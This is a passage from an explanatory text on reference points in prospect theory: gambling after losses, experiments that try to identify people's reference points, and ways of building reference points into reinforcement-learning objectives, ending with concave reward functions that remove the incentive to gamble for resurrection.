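The example agent's wealth starts at 100, rises to 140, falls to 60, stays there for two more steps and recovers to 70. Each entry in the next table is the gap between the agent's wealth and its reference point after the reference point has moved. A letter marks the steps at which the agent would accept gamble A (a one-in-ten chance of winning 40, otherwise losing 5) or gamble B (a one-in-twenty chance of winning 80, otherwise losing 4.5). The choices use the 1992 value function without probability weights, and the bets don't change the wealth path. The agent with old beliefs expects its wealth to stay the same, so the fall is a surprise.

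| Reference point | 100 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed at 100 | 0 | −40 | 40 A | 40 A | 40 A | 30 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0 | −20 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | −1.25 |
| θ = 0.8 after gains, 0.2 after losses | 0 | −8 | 58 | 46 | 37 | 21 |
| Peak | 0 | 0 | 80 B | 80 B | 80 B | 70 B |
| Beliefs one step old | 0 | −40 | 80 B | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Goal of 140 | 40 A | 0 | 80 B | 80 B | 80 B | 70 B |

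An agent that measures from its peak and one that measures from its old beliefs are equally far below their reference points right after the fall, and both take the same long shot. One step later, the agent with old beliefs is no longer below its reference point, but the agent that measures from its peak is still 70 below at the end. Only the agent with a goal of 140 gambles before it has gained or lost anything.

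An agent whose entry has no letter may still take other gambles. The agent with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 refuses A and B throughout, but only because neither prize is close enough to the size of its gap. At any positive gap, it would accept gamble A rescaled so that the prize just covers the gap. If it also had the 1992 probability weights, it would take A or B at every positive gap in the table, and also when comfortably above its reference point, where a small loss only reduces a gain.

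### When the agent's own gambles move its wealth

So far we have assumed that the agent's wealth moves in independent steps of constant size, can fall below zero, and doesn't depend on the agent's choices. The last assumption is the least realistic. If an agent gambles whenever it is below its reference point, its wealth moves in larger steps there and usually falls on average.

Larger steps alone can shorten the time below. Lejay and Pigato study a driftless process whose step size depends on which side of a fixed level it is on (Lejay and Pigato, 2017, *Statistical estimation of the Oscillating Brownian Motion*). In the long run it is below the level with probability

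σ(above) / (σ(above) + σ(below))

*On occupation times of one-dimensional diffusions* (2019) proves the matching result for the average share of time an agent spends above its reference point. If fair bets double the agent's step size whenever it is below, it spends on average a third of its time there, because larger steps carry it back sooner. Its chance of being below for more than nine-tenths of the time falls from 20 to 11 percent. But when it is below, its average shortfall is twice as large, since fair bets can't change its average wealth. An agent that measures from its peak is below it almost always, so doubling its steps doubles the average gap without reducing the time below.

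Unfair bets add a downward drift. An agent that measures from its peak and earns an average of 0.5 per step would have an average gap of 25. If it also takes gamble A at every step, A's average loss of 0.5 cancels its income, and its average gap grows without limit.

*Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) studies Barberis's casino gambler, who always measures from the money he arrived with, when he is offered a series of $1 bets at bad odds. His average number of bets equals his average total loss divided by the average loss per bet. On red at American roulette, a plan that loses $10 on average lasts 190 bets on average. The best plan depends on his highest level so far as well as his reference point. He plays on while he is close to that high, may toss a coin to decide at intermediate distances, and leaves once he has fallen far enough below it. He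 tolerates smaller losses than he would in a fair game, and if the odds are bad enough he doesn't play at all. But Hu and Zhou assume that he carries out the plan he made at the start, and the gamblers who moved their own limits did not.

The adaptation rate matters a lot for an agent that keeps finding bets of the right size. Suppose an agent has 60, measures itself against a fixed 100 and can take the rescaled gamble A at every step, with a one-in-ten chance of winning back the whole gap and otherwise a loss of one-eighth of it. Each loss makes the gap and the next stake 12.5 percent larger. After seven losses the agent has 8.8 left, too little to cover the next stake. It has a 52 percent chance of getting back to 100 before then and a 48 percent chance of ending with 8.8, for an average of 56.4. Without gambling, its chance of getting back to 100 within seven steps of the ordinary walk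 would be about a quarter of one percent.

If the agent's reference point instead closes half the gap at each step, the agent starts from a reference point of 80 and first stakes 2.5. When it loses, the gap grows by an eighth and then halves, so each stake is 56 percent of the last. Even if it never wins, it loses less than 6 in total.

The stakes stay the same after each loss when adaptation closes exactly as much of the gap as a lost bet opens. For bets with gamble A's proportions, this happens when (1 − θ) × 1.125 = 1, or θ = 1/9. At higher rates the stakes shrink after each loss, and at lower rates they grow. The Ohio State students' rate after losses was 0.42, well above 1/9, so their stakes would shrink. A reference point fixed at the peak has a rate of zero after losses, so the stakes grow however small the first loss was.

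## Working out which reference point people use

Whether an agent's stakes grow or shrink after a loss depends on its reference point, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from choices, but a choice also depends on how curved the agent's value function is, how heavily it weighs losses and how much it distorts probabilities. Several combinations of the reference point and these other factors predict the same choice, which economists call an identification problem.

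Suppose the agent that had 100, then 140, and now has 60 can either keep its money or take gamble A, the one-in-ten chance of winning 40. It takes A. Each of these four agents would do the same:

- one that measures from 100, with the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities
- one that measures from 140, with the same value function and the 1992 probability weights
- one that measures from 60 and has those probability weights, but counts losses only 1.4 times as heavily as gains
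- one that measures from 60, with a straight-line value function and undistorted probabilities, but counts losses only 0.8 times as heavily as gains

Only the first two are trying to get back to something they had. The third likes long shots, and the fourth is gain-seeking, meaning that gains count more than equal losses. Both would have taken A even if they hadn't lost anything first.

### Choices that separate the candidates

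Two further choices work better. In the first, the agent with 60 chooses between another 20 for sure and a coin toss for 40 or nothing. In the second, it chooses between 40 for sure and a coin toss for 80 or nothing.

| Reference point | 20 for sure, or a toss for 40 | 40 for sure, or a toss for 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | sure amount | sure amount |
| 100 | toss | sure amount |
| 140 | toss | toss |

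An agent measuring from 60 sees only gains, and diminishing sensitivity makes it prefer the sure amount. An agent measuring from 140 sees no outcome above its reference point, so it takes the toss. An agent measuring from 100 takes the toss for 40, which cannot end above its reference point, but loss aversion makes it decline the toss for 80, which could end 40 above or 40 below.

These predictions depend on the direction of the curvature, not its exact amount. Probability weighting strengthens most of them, since people tend to treat an even chance as slightly less than even. The loss weight matters in only one cell. A gain-seeking agent that measures from 100 would also toss for 80, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it measures from 140.

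The pair also fails if the offer itself moves the reference point. An agent that measures from the guaranteed amount will take the sure amount both times, as if it measured from 60. The strength of its preference might distinguish it from an agent that does measure from 60. With the 1992 value function, an agent measuring from 60 gives up a sure gain of 40 for a chance to gain 80 if that chance is above 54 percent, while one measuring from the guaranteed 100 needs 69 percent. But an agent that measures from 60 and has the 1992 probability weights needs 71 percent, so anyone who ignores the weights will probably mistake it for one that measures from the guarantee. The alternative is to ask many questions and estimate the reference point, value function and weights together.

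### Six rules and seventy choices

Baillon and colleagues did this with 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. They compared six rules for choosing a reference point, all of which need only the payoffs and probabilities on offer. In one of their questions, the options were a 55 percent chance of 224 lei (the Moldovan currency) and otherwise 416, or a 25 percent chance of 95, a 70 percent chance of 352 and a 5 percent chance of 480. The rules give very different reference points:

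| Rule | Reference point in this question |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 0, no winnings beyond the fee for taking part |
| MaxMin, the best guaranteed outcome | 224 |
| MinMax, the lower of the two top prizes | 416 |
| Most likely payoff | 352 |
| Expected value of each option | 310 and 294 |
| The gamble itself | the whole distribution of each option |

Under MaxMin, a person takes the better of the two options' worst outcomes as the reference point. This is a security level, because they can make sure of getting at least that much. The idea grew out of work by Hershey and Schoemaker in 1985, in which people choosing between a sure amount and a gamble treated the sure amount as their reference point. Patients and other subjects who thought aloud about medical gambles often did the same, talking about the years of life they could gain or lose compared with the certain option.

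The last two rules are based on expectations. In the older disappointment theories, people measure outcomes from the gamble's expected value, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model of early commitment, they measure them from the gamble itself.

To compare the rules fairly, Baillon and colleagues put them all into one model:

value of a gamble = average payoff + prospect-theory value measured from the reference point

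If the reference point is a distribution, the second term is an average over it. The exponent, the loss weight and the probability weights enter the same way under every rule, so a difference in fit should come from the reference point. The model also allows for mistakes, which become less likely as the better option's advantage grows.

Each subject made 70 choices. A computer search picked questions that overlapped as little as possible in what they revealed. Most paired options had similar average payoffs, because researchers learn nothing when one option is obviously better. On average, one subject in three played out one of their choices, picked at random, for real money. These subjects won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary in Moldova, and two of them won about 600, a week's salary.

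The Bayesian estimation started from deliberately vague assumptions about every quantity and updated them using the subjects' choices. It gave each subject their own parameters but assumed that these came from a common distribution, which kept the estimates for someone who answered erratically near the group average. It then gave each person a probability of using each rule. One subject almost certainly used MaxMin, for instance, while another had a 60 percent probability of using the gamble itself as the reference point and a 25 percent probability of using MinMax.

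### The status quo and the best guarantee

The median estimated shares were 30 percent for the status quo, 30 percent for MaxMin, 20 percent for the gamble itself, 10 percent for MinMax, 6 percent for the expected value and 1 percent for the most likely payoff. For 107 subjects, a single rule had a probability of at least half, and about 70 percent of these subjects used the status quo or MaxMin. Baillon and colleagues conclude that these two rules account for over 60 percent of subjects and that at most 20 percent used an expectation, although the medians for the two expectation rules, the gamble itself and the expected value, add up to 26 percent.

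The ranking held up when Baillon and colleagues changed the model, and the two leading rules always covered between 60 and 75 percent of subjects. The smaller shares were less stable. When probability weighting was removed from the expectation rules only, the share of subjects using the gamble itself as their reference point fell from 20 to 10 percent, and the share using MaxMin rose to 44 percent. Changing an assumption about probabilities can therefore reassign a tenth or more of the subjects to a different reference point.

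Baillon and colleagues also checked whether they had missed an important rule by fitting the model to 69 questions and predicting the answer to the seventieth. The model was right about 70 percent of the time. When subjects answered five of the questions twice, they gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, so Baillon and colleagues infer that only noise remained unexplained. That inference is a little generous, because someone who gives her preferred answer 81 percent of the time gives the same answer twice only 69 percent of the time. A model that knew everyone's preferences might therefore have done better than 70 percent.

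The experiment's larger limitation for understanding gambling after losses is that nobody in it had lost anything. Baillon and colleagues kept every payoff above zero so that subjects wouldn't leave with less money than they came with. They also left out reference-point rules based on earlier choices, because these raise questions about how far back people look and how they update, and rules based on goals and aspirations, because these require asking people about themselves.

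If we give the agent with 60 a choice between keeping its money and gamble A, five of the six rules put the reference point at 60 or within half a unit of it. The sixth uses the gamble itself as the reference point, and an agent with the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities also refuses under that rule. None of the six uses the past level of 100 or 140, so we can't learn from the experiment how many people would keep measuring from 100 after a fall.

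MaxMin also makes an odd prediction for losses. Under MaxMin, a person choosing between losing 50 for sure and tossing a coin to lose 100 or nothing would measure from the sure loss. The coin toss would then offer a gain or loss of 50, so a loss-averse person would take the sure loss. But the median student at Berkeley and Stanford would have tossed the coin. MaxMin may describe how people choose among gains but work badly when they are trying to avoid a loss.

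### Changing what people expect

Other experiments change people's expectations without changing what they own. If behaviour changes, the status quo can't be the whole explanation.

In the effort version, workers know that chance will decide whether they are paid per task or get a fixed sum regardless of how much they do. A worker who expects a large fixed sum will feel a loss if she earns little from the tasks, so she should work more. In the exchange version, the experimenter gives people an object and varies the chance that they will end up with it.

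Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) found that effort responds as predicted if people use their expectations as the reference point, and Ericson and Fuster (2011) found the same for exchange. Heffetz and List (2014), studying exchange, and Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), studying effort, found weaker or contradictory effects. Baillon and colleagues add that a MaxMin reference point fits the 2011 effort data as well as an expectations-based one does.

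Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. Earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss averse, but Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that gain-seeking people respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. The average response across both groups could then be close to zero even if everyone's reference point is what they expect. In two experiments with 1,524 people in total, the team measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing any expectations.

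### Transcribing Greek for an uncertain wage

In the effort experiment, 500 people recruited at the University of California, San Diego, decided how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at each of 30 piece rates. Ten rates were fixed and 20 were uncertain, such as an even chance of 30 cents or 10 cents per row instead of a sure 20 cents. An uncertain rate makes a loss-averse worker do less and a gain-seeking worker do more, because each extra row widens the gap between the higher and lower possible earnings.

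They then chose how much to work under two further schemes. Under both, a worker had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents per row. Otherwise, she would receive $20 or nothing, regardless of her work. The low-expectation scheme had a 5 percent chance of the $20 and a 45 percent chance of nothing, and the high-expectation scheme swapped these two chances. The next table uses the formulas of Campos-Mercade and colleagues to show what one more row is worth to the worker, in cents.

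| Weight on losses | Even chance of 30 or 10 cents | Low expectations | High expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (loss averse) | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 (neutral) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 22.5 | 12 | 8 |

After leaving out 47 people whose answers didn't vary or didn't fit the model, the researchers estimated that 71 percent of the rest were loss averse and 29 percent gain-seeking. These labels are rough, since the estimates for half of the people were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

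Workers offered to do about 26 percent more work under high expectations. The increase was larger for people with higher loss weights, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only 0.18. The gain-seeking group also did slightly more under high expectations, although the model predicts that it would do less.

### Swapping a thermos for a picnic mat

The exchange experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, shows the cancelling more clearly. Each person received one of two objects, such as a USB stick or a set of pens. They said how much they liked and wanted each object and which they would keep. Those with an unusually strong preference for the object they had received counted as loss averse.

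Participants received one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could keep it or swap it for the other. In some sessions, people who chose to keep their object had a 50 percent chance of being made to swap it anyway. A loss-averse person dislikes that uncertainty and may prefer to swap at once. In the model, someone with a loss weight of 1.5 tries to keep an object only if it is worth at least 1.67 times the alternative, while someone with a weight of 0.5 does so even if it is worth only 0.6 times as much. Without the forced swaps, both would choose the object they valued more.

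On average, facing a possible forced swap made no difference, and 38 percent of people swapped either way. But people with low loss weights swapped less when they faced one, and people with high loss weights swapped more. The fitted line implies a drop of 23 percentage points at a loss weight of 0.5 and a rise of 21 points at 2.5. It crosses zero at a loss weight of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 1, so some mildly loss-averse people also responded in the wrong direction. Campos-Mercade and colleagues take this as a sign that things other than expectations also influence behaviour, such as the status quo, anchoring and limited attention.

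The estimated share of gain-seekers was 24 percent here, close to the 29 percent in the effort experiment and the 28 percent among the same workers in a few money gambles. The share is similar across measures, but the measures classify different workers as gain-seekers. A worker's loss weight from the money gambles correlated at only 0.09 with their loss weight from the work decisions and didn't predict how they responded to expectations.

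### How far the two bodies of work conflict

Differences in loss aversion alone can't reconcile the two sets of results, because Baillon and colleagues also let the loss weight vary by subject and still found few who measured from expectations. MaxMin may explain the 2011 effort data, but it can't explain the Greek transcriptions, because both schemes there could pay nothing and so the best guaranteed outcome was zero in each. The top prize and the most likely result were also the same in both. Only the probabilities changed, so of the six rules, only the two based on expectations give different reference points for the two schemes.

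The studies tested different things, however. Baillon and colleagues looked for the single rule that best fits each person's choices between unfamiliar gambles, so someone influenced only a little by expectations would be classified under another rule. Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested whether a change in expectations has any effect, and it can have a modest one even when the status quo has a strong influence. It is also harder to form an expectation about a gamble that has just appeared on a screen than about a wage scheme you are planning your work around. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the early-commitment model to choices that weren't made long in advance. They couldn't test the version in which the reference point is the option a person plans to choose, because that model refers to itself and they couldn't estimate it.

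It seems that most people measure from something present, either what they have or what they can be sure of, and that strong expectations shift this point for many of them. Neither study shows how people behave after a setback. In the evidence closer to that situation, game shows point to expectations, sales near old price peaks point to those peaks, and the prices at which students would feel neutral point to purchase prices.

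### Letting the theory choose

In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) proposes a model that specifies the reference point, so researchers would not have to infer it. Each candidate reference point divides the possible outcomes into gains and losses, and the person uses the one that maximizes the value of the gains minus a penalty for the losses. The model leaves probabilities undistorted and derives the loss weight from the slopes of the gain and loss curves, so only two curvature parameters remain to estimate.

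The model predicts that the penalty for losses shrinks as the range of payoffs widens, so people should switch choices at different probabilities when an experimenter spreads the prizes further apart. Charles-Cadogan cites earlier experiments that found this kind of shift. His own test, which he describes as exploratory, is a small pilot on 250 problems from a large public set of risky choices. He claims that the model is the only possible one only among theories that satisfy a list of restrictions, including one on how losses enter.

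In this model, a larger prize shrinks the penalty for a possible loss, so an agent accepts a long shot with a sufficiently large prize even if it has lost nothing. The reference point depends only on the outcomes currently available, so two agents with 60 and the same options must have the same reference point, even if one of them had 140 yesterday. This solves the identification problem by ruling out the kind of memory that could make an agent gamble to recover its losses.

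### A test for behaviour after a setback

Giving people the same money and the same options after different, randomly assigned histories is the most direct test of whether the past matters. Random assignment should make curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting similar across the groups, so any difference in choices must come from the history. Four histories would separate most of the candidate reference points. The table shows the reference point just after the last change, for people who expect to keep what they have unless someone warns them.

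| History | Status quo or best guarantee | Starting level | Expectation | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100, then 60 without warning | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100, then 60 after a full warning | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 100, then 140, then 60 without warning | 60 | 100 | 140 | 140 |

If the warned group takes fewer tosses than the unwarned one, expectations matter. If the group that reached 140 still tosses for 80 when those who fell straight from 100 do not, people are probably measuring from the peak or from a recent expectation. A fifth group that knows the rise will be temporary could distinguish between these two reference points.

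Such a test would have to include both gains and losses, because reference points may move at different speeds after each. In the market model of *Reference Points Driven Investors' Demand, Disposition Effect and Momentum in Stock Returns* (De Giorgi, Kachel and Leitner, 2026), the disposition effect appears only if investors' reference points adapt differently after gains than after losses. Some groups would also need to wait days or weeks before choosing, to measure how long a loss affects people's choices.

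Campos-Mercade and colleagues' results are a reason to measure each person's attitude to gains and losses beforehand, using the same kind of gamble, and to recruit enough people that opposite responses don't cancel out. The experimenter should leave those first gambles unresolved until the end, because their outcomes would create new gains and losses. *An Approach to Testing Reference Points* proposes a complementary method that assumes little about the shape of the value function and allows people to differ in many ways. It demonstrates the method in an experiment on whether salience helps set the reference point.

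The losses would have to be real, but few researchers want people to leave with less money than they brought. The die experiments avoided this by giving people money first and then taking some of it back, but people may not treat money they received ten minutes ago as their own.

Finally, the same people would need to choose whether to take gambles A and B. The coin tosses pay the same on average as the sure amounts, so taking them may reveal only a person's reference point, not a willingness to give up money on average for a chance of reaching it. If people whose coin-toss choices suggest a reference point of 100 then choose A, and those whose choices suggest 140 choose B, the reference point would have predicted which bad bet each group took.

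## How a reference point enters a learning agent's objective

An engineer can write a reference point into a program, whereas an experimenter has to infer a person's reference point from choices. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, and an ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest average return. If each reward is a change in wealth, the agent that went from 100 to 140 to 60 has received +40 and −80, and its return so far is −40.

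An ordinary agent has no reference point, and an engineer can't give it one just by subtracting a number from the return. Subtracting 100 from every return lowers every policy's average return by 100, so the best policy stays the best. A reference point changes choices only if the value function curves, kinks or jumps at that point.

Subtracting a constant from each reward is also harmless if every episode has the same number of steps, but not if the agent can end an episode early. Suppose it can earn a total of 10 in two steps or 15 in ten steps. It prefers the 15. If the engineer takes 1 off every reward, the totals become 8 and 5, and it prefers the quicker option.

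### A value function on the whole return

The most direct method is to add up the rewards of an episode and apply the value function to the total. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as a way to make programs serve human preferences. Without probability weights, the agent maximizes

average of v(return − x₀)

where x₀ is the reference point. With x₀ = 0 and rewards that are changes in wealth, the agent measures from the wealth it started with.

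Prashanth and colleagues tested the idea on simulated traffic lights, using the 1992 value function and probability weights. The reference point was the delay drivers would have had under fixed-timing lights, so a shorter delay was a gain and a longer one a loss. They trained one program on the average delay, another on the value function alone, and a third on the value function with probability weights. The third scored highest and the first lowest, but all three were scored on the objective the third was trained on. The test shows that the method can optimize such an objective, but gives no evidence that drivers would prefer the result.

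An agent of this kind must keep track of what it has earned. An ordinary agent doesn't need to, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. It can value a state as the average of the next reward plus the value of the next state, which is the Bellman equation. With a curved value function, past rewards can change which option is best. Suppose two agents both have 60 and can take gamble A, the one-in-ten chance of winning 40. One has lost 40 since the episode began and the other started with 60. With x₀ = 0, the first accepts and the second refuses.

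Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an agent's objective depends only on the final return, the agent needs to track just the current state, the time and its total reward so far, not its whole history. Such an agent can't tell whether its total fell directly from 100 to 60 or rose to 140 first. To measure losses from its peak, it would have to record the peak separately.

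Bäuerle and Rieder showed in 2014 that, with undistorted probabilities, only linear and exponential utility functions let an agent ignore its past rewards in general. With an exponential function, past rewards multiply the value of every outcome by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Lepel and Barakat found that probability weights can make past rewards matter even with an exponential function. Weights can also make it best to choose partly at random, as they did for the casino gambler who used a coin to decide when to leave.

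Their simplest experiment gives a program two choices. In the first, it can gain 2 for certain or take an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In the second, it can lose 2 for certain or take an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. A program trained to maximize its average reward gambles in the first and accepts the sure loss in the second. A program with a reference point of zero takes the sure gain in the first and gambles in the second, where it loses 0.5 more on average in exchange for a chance of losing nothing.

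That result depends on Lepel and Barakat's exponent of 0.6, which makes the curve more bent than usual. Without probability weights, the program takes the losing gamble only if the exponent is below about 0.76. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, it would accept the sure loss, with or without the 1992 weights.

They also varied x₀ directly, training programs to trade bitcoin for dollars on market data. Lower reference points led to higher scores, mostly because the same profit counts as a larger gain when measured from a lower level. The scores don't show whether programs with high reference points took more risk, which a test of gambling for resurrection would need to measure.

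### A value function on each reward

An engineer can instead apply the value function at every step and add up the results. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) defines the value of an action as the prospect-theory value of its immediate cost plus the discounted average value of what follows. This restores a relation like the Bellman equation, so the agent can learn step by step without keeping track of its past rewards.

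Forgetting earlier losses has a large effect on how an agent gambles after them. If each reward is a change in wealth and the reference point is zero, the agent always measures gains and losses from its current wealth. After its wealth falls to 60, it refuses gamble A because the loss happened in an earlier step. The method is meant to imitate human operators, but it could not reproduce the behavior of casino customers who raise their bets after losing earlier in the same visit.

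The same problem returns if the engineer sets a target for each step. Suppose the reference point is a reward of 40 per step and the agent can either do nothing or take gamble A. Doing nothing leaves it 40 short, the same position as the agent that has 60 and measures from 100, so it accepts A under the 1992 function without weights. Winning meets the target for that step only, and at the next step the agent is 40 short again. It keeps accepting A however rich it is, and loses 0.5 per step on average.

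The total also depends on how the rewards are divided into steps. A loss of 40 in one step counts as −57.8, and four losses of 10 together count as −68.3, although the agent ends up with the same wealth either way.

In *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, Borkar and Chandak (2021) apply the distortion to a different quantity, the future reward that the agent perceives. Q-learning is a common method in which an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the future reward that each action will bring in each state. Their version passes this reward through a curve that enlarges gains and shrinks losses relative to a reference point. That is the reverse of loss aversion, so the agent may accept gamble A even when it measures from 60, as a strongly gain-seeking person would. Borkar and Chandak show that the agent's estimates still converge to equilibria.

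### A value function on prediction errors

The third place is inside the learning rule. Earlier work, also titled *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, noted that there was no obvious way to learn from experience alone when an exponential function transforms the return. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a utility function to the prediction error, which is the difference between what the agent got and what it had estimated. In Q-learning the rule has this form:

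δ = reward + γ × (best estimate in the next state) − Q

new Q = Q + α × u(δ)

Here δ is the prediction error, γ discounts the future, α is the learning rate and u is the utility function. If u(δ) = δ, the update is ordinary Q-learning. That same update is also the adaptation rule for reference points, with Q as the reference point and α as the adaptation rate θ.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of an action at 100, and the action ends the episode with a reward of 60. The prediction error is −40. With α = 0.1, an ordinary agent lowers its estimate to 96. An agent that applies the 1992 value function u to the error gets u(−40) = −57.8 and lowers its estimate to 94.2. If the reward were 140 instead, u(40) would be 25.7 and this agent would raise its estimate only to 102.6, compared with 104 for the ordinary agent.

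For errors of this size, the effective adaptation rate is therefore 0.14 after a loss and 0.06 after a gain. The Ohio State students, by contrast, adapted faster to gains. If outcomes follow a random walk and u is piecewise linear with a loss weight of 2.25, the agent is below its reference point only 40 percent of the time, because loss aversion in the update rule makes the reference point pessimistic.

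Pessimism also acts like a change in the probabilities, as Shen and colleagues point out. With the same straight lines, an agent that takes gamble A many times ends up valuing it at about −2.9, although A loses only 0.5 on average. A would lose about 2.9 on average if the chance of winning were 4.7 percent instead of 10.

The next table applies the 1992 value function, without probability weights, in all three places. The agent faces the first choice after a fall from 100 to 60, and the second with no losses so far. For prediction errors, the entries are the values at which the estimates settle if the agent learns slowly.

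| Where the value function sits | Keep 60, or gamble A | Lose 50, or toss a coin to lose 100 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole return | −57.8 or −57.7: gambles | −70.4 or −64.7: tosses |
| Each reward | 0 or −5.8: keeps 60 | −70.4 or −64.7: tosses |
| Prediction errors | 0 or −3.6: keeps 60 | −50 or −71.5: takes the sure loss |

In the last row, the agent does not seek risk among losses, even though the curve is convex there. Once it has learned what the coin toss is worth, its estimate lies between the two outcomes, so losing nothing counts as a gain and losing 100 as a loss. Loss aversion then lowers the toss's value, while the sure loss brings no surprise and keeps its plain value of −50. Kőszegi and Rabin's person, who got used to a planned payment, was cautious for a similar reason.

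There is some evidence that people learn in roughly this way. Shen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made a series of investment decisions. The model with transformed prediction errors fitted the choices significantly better than the ordinary one, and the fitted curves were consistent with prospect theory. Its value estimates also correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, while the ordinary model's estimates did not. This supports the idea that people measure outcomes against a learned estimate, but it doesn't establish how long a loss keeps affecting their choices.

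### Dissatisfaction as a reason to explore

A reference point can also help an agent learn, even without a curved value function. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) gave simulated agents a reward with three parts: the ordinary reward, its difference from what the agent expected, and its difference from an aspiration level. These agents learned faster than agents given only the ordinary reward in a wide range of environments. Comparison with the aspiration level accounted for most of the improvement, because it encouraged exploration. Comparison with expectations helped mainly where rewards were rare or changed over time.

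Comparing rewards with an aspiration level encourages exploration, as a small example shows. One lever gives a reward of 5 and another gives 10. The agent starts with an estimate of zero for both and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. If it tries the first lever first, its estimate for that lever becomes 5, and it never tries the second. If the agent instead subtracts an aspiration level of 8 from every reward, the first lever gives −3, which is worse than the zero for the untried lever, so the agent switches. The second lever gives +2, so the agent stays with it.

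This is consistent with the earlier point about constants, because subtracting 8 still leaves the second lever 5 better than the first. The subtraction changes how soon the agent finds that out, and starting both estimates at 8 would have the same effect. Because the comparison is linear, an agent that knows the odds of gamble A still refuses it, however far the agent is below its aspiration level.

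The agents did poorly when comparisons went unchecked or when there were too many similar options. In the example, both levers fall short of an aspiration level of 12, so the agent tries each of the other levers once before settling on the best. With hundreds of levers that all pay about 10, it wastes hundreds of steps. The agents with comparisons were also less happy, in that they felt less reward while earning more.

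### Varying the reference point in games

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, compare three moving reference points in the same learning agent. They simulate games between ordinary learning agents and agents with the 1992 value function and weights, which stand in for people. Each stand-in learns ordinary estimates and applies the value function only when it chooses an action. Its reference point is a running average of its own payoffs, its estimate of the value of its current state, or a running average of its opponent's payoffs.

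The running averages keep 95 percent of their old value at each step, so θ is 0.05 and a gap takes about 14 steps to halve. That is slow compared with the students' rates. This θ is also below 1/9, the threshold under which an agent that keeps taking a rescaled gamble A raises its stakes after each loss.

In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection, whatever the reference point. The two exceptions both involved the learning agent with the value function. In one, it cooperated about 10 percent of the time. Its reference point followed the payoffs of an opponent that knew the game from the start, and was much higher than in the other pairings because that opponent earned more. In the other, two such learners remembered the last two rounds, and each used its own average payoff as its reference point. Waldner and colleagues don't know why either exception occurred.

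The prisoner's dilemma is a weak test of reference points, because any value function that rises with the payoff favours defecting. When these agents don't defect, the reason may have more to do with how they learn than with their reference points.

### Long shots without a reference point

An agent may gamble near ruin even if nobody gave it a reference point. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that maximizes its expected discounted reward in an environment where falling to zero ends the run with a large penalty.

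In one version, the safe action always loses 16. The risky one wins 30 with probability 0.40 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. The best policy is to gamble when the agent has 16 or less, because the safe action would then ruin it at the next step. The gamble gives it a 40 percent chance of postponing ruin, which helps because a later penalty counts for less. In all 69 environments of this declining type that Chen tried, the agent gambled in the states nearest to ruin.

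When the environment is favourable, the same objective makes the agent cautious. If the safe action gains 1 and the risky one gains 5.1 on average but can lose 30, the agent takes the safe action when its wealth is 30 or less. Its attitude to risk depends on how close it is to zero and whether it has a safe way to move away from zero, not on its past wealth.

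## Reward functions that leave no reason to gamble for resurrection

Chen's agent gambles near ruin even though it has no reference point, so moving the reference point can't fully solve the problem. The shape of the value function matters more. If the value function is concave everywhere, meaning it never bends upward, the agent refuses every gamble that loses money on average, wherever its reference point is.

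The proof takes one line. Let w be the agent's present wealth, X its wealth after the gamble, r its reference point and v an increasing, concave value function. Then

average of v(X − r) ≤ v(average of X − r) < v(w − r)

The first step is Jensen's inequality. A concave curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points, so the average value of several outcomes can't exceed the value of the average outcome. The second step holds because v is increasing and the gamble leaves the agent with less than w on average. Moving r only shifts the curve sideways, so both steps still hold.

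Gamble A has a one-in-ten chance of winning 40 and otherwise loses 5, so it leaves the agent with 60 holding 59.5 on average. An agent with a concave value function likes the gamble no more than a certain 59.5, so it keeps its 60. The same argument applies to any plan made from a limited number of losing bets, because no stopping rule can give such a series a positive average. It also applies to an agent that measures from several expected levels at once, because an average of concave functions is concave.

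If a reward function isn't concave, a straight line between some two of its points passes above the curve. An agent whose wealth lies between those points prefers a fair gamble that ends at one or the other, and still prefers it when the odds are slightly worse than fair. The reference point determines which levels of wealth fall in that range, and therefore when the agent will gamble.

The result assumes that the agent weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. With the 1992 probability weights, even an agent with a linear value function would value gamble A at about +3.6 and accept it.

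### Loss aversion without the convex region

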